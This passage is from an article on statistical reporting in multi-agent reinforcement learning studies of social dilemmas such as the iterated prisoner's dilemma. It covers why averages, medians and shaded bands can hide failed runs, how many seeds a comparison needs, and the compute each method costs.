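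Weng and Lee recorded the moves of 900 agents over 5,000 steps in each of 30 runs, a total of 135 million moves. Since all 900 agents in a run used the same network, these moves come from only 30 independently trained networks.

### What averages hide

If six pairs in the IPD end in lasting cooperation, at −1 per round, and four end in mutual defection, at −2, the average is −1.4, a payoff no pair earned. Ten pairs that each cooperate in 60% of rounds and mutually defect in the rest would produce the same average. A user could train several pairs and keep one that cooperates in the first case, but every pair is unreliable in the second.

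The standard deviation can help to tell these cases apart. If all payoffs lie between a and b and their average is m, the standard deviation cannot exceed

√[(m − a)(b − m)],

and it reaches this limit only if every run ends at a or b. For an average of −1.4, the limit is 0.49. In Foerster and colleagues' IPD experiments, the limit is 0.38 for LOLA with sampled gradients and 0.24 with exact ones, assuming that each pair's payoff was between −2 and −1. They reported 0.34 and 0.19. Most of the variation therefore probably came from a minority of pairs that failed, rather than from small differences among all of them.

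Readers also have to work out what lies behind LOLA's original Coin Game result, in which about 80% of the coins that agents picked up were their own colour. All ten pairs could have been near 80%, or six pairs could have taken only their own coins while the other four took every coin they could, which would make about 50% of those four pairs' coins their own colour. The standard error would be close to zero in the first case and about eight percentage points in the second. A plot of all ten pairs' results would have shown which case was true.

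### Average policies that no agent follows

Averaging the cooperation probabilities of strategies across runs can be even more misleading. Suppose 16 runs learn tit-for-tat and four learn to always defect. The average policy, which no run learned, cooperates with probability 0.8 in the opening round and after the partner has cooperated, and never after the partner has defected.

Two agents that followed this policy would defect in response to a fifth of each other's cooperative moves. Their cooperation rate would fall from 80% in the first round to 11% in the tenth. With LOLA's payoffs and discount factor, they would average −1.86 per round, whereas the 20 real pairs average −1.2 because 16 of them cooperate in every round.

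One of the average policies that Zhao and colleagues report for LOLA with the transformed table may hide a split like this. At most cooperation factors, these agents cooperated only after CD, when only their partner had defected. But at a factor of 1.6, their average probability of cooperating was 0.87 after CD and 0.10 in each of the other four situations.

One explanation is that all the agents began to cooperate occasionally. A simpler one, which reproduces the whole row, is that 18 of the 20 runs still learned the old policy, cooperating with a probability of about 0.97 after CD, while the other two learned its opposite and cooperated everywhere except after CD. Pairs that learned the opposite policy would cooperate from the opening round onward, so LOLA would have found lasting cooperation in 10% of runs.

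The published success rate would not reveal these two runs either, because Zhao and colleagues' test for tit-for-tat rejects agents that usually cooperate after mutual defection, and the agents in these runs would do so. Determining which explanation is right would require the 20 individual policies.

Averaging the two parts of a reciprocity test separately also hides whether the same runs passed both. If 80% of runs cooperate with their training partner and 80% defect against a defector, the share that does both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. If half the runs produce unconditional cooperators and half produce unconditional defectors, each part of the test has a 50% success rate even though no agent reciprocates.

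### Medians and the interquartile mean

Researchers sometimes replace the average with a statistic that gives less weight to extreme results. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. They recommended it for benchmarks with many tasks, such as Atari video games, where very high scores on a few games can dominate an ordinary average.

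The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of runs, but in a social dilemma the bottom quarter may contain the runs that matter. If 16 of 20 runs cooperate and four defect, it leaves out the four defecting runs and six of the cooperative ones. The remaining ten all cooperate, so the interquartile mean indicates full cooperation.

For runs that end in either full cooperation or full defection, the interquartile mean depends on the success rate as follows:

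| Runs that cooperate, out of 20 | Ordinary average | Interquartile mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 12 | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| 15 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

A method therefore appears to succeed every time even if it fails in a quarter of its runs, and to fail every time even if it succeeds in a quarter. The median is worse, because one or two more successful runs can move it from 0% to 100%.

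Agarwal and colleagues also proposed a better tool for this purpose, the performance profile, which plots the share of runs that score above each threshold. If 16 of 20 runs cooperate and the rest defect, the curve stays flat at 80% between the payoffs for defection and cooperation, so readers can see both the split and the success rate. Researchers also don't have to choose a single threshold for success.

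Publishing both the average and the median can expose errors. Khan and colleagues give both, in separate tables, for the grid version of the IPD. When the shaping agent was the Good Shepherd, an earlier method without memory, its partner's average reward was 24.35, with a standard deviation of 0.83, and the median was 6.84. A median is never more than one standard deviation from the average, but these differ by 17.51. Even if 0.83 were the standard error over 100 trials, the standard deviation would be only 8.3. The two tables must therefore summarise different data, or one of them contains a mistake.

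### What the shaded bands mean

Most learning curves have a shaded band around the average, but its meaning varies. Meulemans and colleagues shade the standard deviation in their five-seed experiments, the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile in an experiment with 32 seeds, and the standard error in one with 64. The choice has a large effect when runs either succeed or fail. The following bands all describe 16 successes in 20 runs:

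| Band | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation either side | 39% | 121% |
| One standard error either side | 71% | 89% |
| 25th to 75th percentile | 100% | 100% |
| Exact 95% binomial interval | 56% | 94% |

The standard deviation measures how much runs differ, while the standard error measures how precisely the experiment estimates their average. With 64 runs, the standard error is an eighth of the standard deviation, so a standard-error band can be narrow even when many runs fail. The percentile band has no width here because both percentiles fall among the cooperative runs.

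Lee and colleagues shade 95% t-intervals, which assume that averages vary roughly along a bell curve. That assumption is reasonable when all runs succeed and differ only slightly. But if four of five runs had cooperated and one had defected, the interval would extend from 24% to 136%. If all five had cooperated fully, it would have no width, even though five perfect runs are weak evidence of reliability. Copies of DUOS nearly always cooperated by the end of self-play, so none of its five seeds can have failed completely. The t-interval shows how similar those five results were, but it is little help in estimating how likely a sixth training run would be to fail.

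### How many runs a comparison needs

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* that averages over a few seeds can easily mislead. They trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much that they looked like results from different algorithms.

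The same thing can easily happen with cooperation. Suppose that six of an algorithm's ten runs succeed and a researcher divides the runs at random into two groups of five. There is a 52% chance that one group has at least two more successes than the other, a difference in success rate of at least 40 percentage points.

The number of runs needed for a comparison depends on the size of the difference. A common target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂ and their average is p̄, the approximate number of runs per method is

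n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

For success rates of 60% and 90%, the formula gives 31.5, which rounds up to 32 runs per method. It slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly instead of relying on a bell curve, requires about 38.

The next table gives the power of Fisher's test for smaller experiments:

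| Runs per method | Power for 60% against 90% | Power for 10% against 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 74% |
| 10 | 15% | 96% |
| 20 | 49% | Over 99% |
| 38 | About 80% | Over 99% |

Five runs per method are often enough to distinguish an algorithm that nearly always defects from one that nearly always cooperates, but they are almost useless for comparing two algorithms that both cooperate most of the time. As methods improve, researchers therefore need more runs to show that a new one is better than the last.

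Advice written for fully cooperative games may recommend too few runs for social dilemmas. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, recommended ten independent runs per task. Ten may be enough when scores vary gradually around an average, but when each run either succeeds or fails, ten runs would detect the difference between success rates of 60% and 90% only 15% of the time.

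These calculations apply to outcomes scored as success or failure. A continuous measure, such as the probability of cooperating after a defection, can reveal a difference with fewer runs if it varies little between seeds. It helps much less if the runs split into two groups.

### Better reporting

The easiest improvement is to show every run. A plot with one point per run could put the payoff between training partners on one axis and the payoff against a defector on the other. Reciprocators, unconditional cooperators and defectors would appear in different places, and readers could see whether the agents that do well with their training partners also do well against a defector. Publishing each agent's final payoff in a small data file would let others apply a different threshold without retraining the agents.

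Researchers should also report the number of successes, the number of runs and an exact confidence interval for the success rate. They need to choose the test for success in advance, as Lee and colleagues mostly did, and the length of training, because agents that cooperate halfway through a run may later stop.

Average payoffs need a different kind of interval. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much the average changes. Each draw should take a whole training run with all its test games, because drawing individual games would treat 100 tests of one agent as 100 trained agents. For cross-play, each draw should take an agent or a training run rather than a pair, because one agent can appear in many pairs.

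The bootstrap cannot compensate for a very small sample. If four of five runs succeed, about a third of the new samples will contain no failed run. The resulting 95% interval for the success rate is 40% to 100%, narrower than the exact interval of 28% to 99%. If all five succeed, every new sample contains only successes, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

Researchers who tune their settings should test the chosen ones on fresh seeds, since the best tuning score is probably partly due to luck. Meulemans and colleagues chose settings with three seeds, then reported results from five new ones. For the IPD, they list 24 combinations of settings. If they tried them all, they used 72 runs per method for tuning and five for the final result. Trying half as many combinations would have freed 36 runs, enough to increase the final result from five runs to 41.

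Studies should also tune every method equally. Meulemans and colleagues ran a sweep for every method, but when training against independent learners in CleanUp-lite, they multiplied only COALA-PG's rewards by 0.1. They don't explain why, and reward scaling is not among the settings they list in the sweep. Scaling can affect how well a network learns to estimate rewards, so COALA-PG may have had an advantage unrelated to its main idea.

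### The cost of more runs

Most of these reporting practices require almost no extra compute, but additional training can require a great deal. Comparing two methods with 38 runs each takes 76 runs. The table uses the training times that researchers report to estimate the compute needed.

| Method and game | Time for one run | Time for 76 runs on the same hardware, one after another |
|---|---|---|
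| LOQA, IPD | 15 minutes on one processor | 19 hours |
| LOLA or POLA, IPD with full memory | 8–10 hours on one processor | 25–32 days |
| LOLA or POLA, Coin Game | 24 hours on one processor | 76 days |
| SHAPER, grid version of the IPD | 5 days on eight processors | 380 days |

For the IPD, computing time is a weak reason for using only three or five runs. For the Coin Game, a laboratory with ten processors could finish a larger set of runs in about eight days. The SHAPER comparison would take Khan and colleagues about 50 days, excluding tuning, even if they used all 64 of their processors for nothing else.

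Researchers with limited computing power can reasonably defend using few runs, because a rule requiring 38 would restrict large experiments to a few wealthy laboratories and discourage work on more realistic games. One compromise is to measure reliability with many runs in a small game, then use a few runs to test whether the method also works in a larger one. Zhao and colleagues came close to this, with 20 runs per setting for one-step memory and 10 for full memory. The compromise has a limit, because LOLA's reliability with five-number policies did not carry over to neural networks.

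A stronger defence is that some claims need only one successful run. For example, a single pair of self-interested agents that learns to reciprocate from random starting behaviour proves that such agents can do so, even if fifty other runs fail. Other researchers can load the trained agents, play against them and confirm that they cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors.

But the number of attempts still matters to anyone who wants to use the method. If it succeeds in 5% of runs, a user must train 20 pairs on average to get one that reciprocates. The user must also recognise that pair and persuade both sides to adopt it, which may be impossible when the agents belong to different owners.

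Many papers also make claims that one run cannot support. Zhao and colleagues' main claim is that POLA learns reciprocity "more reliably than LOLA", which is a claim about success rates. Showing that a method fails also takes many runs. Independent learners in their one-step IPD had zero successes in 20 runs, which is still compatible with a success rate of up to 17%.
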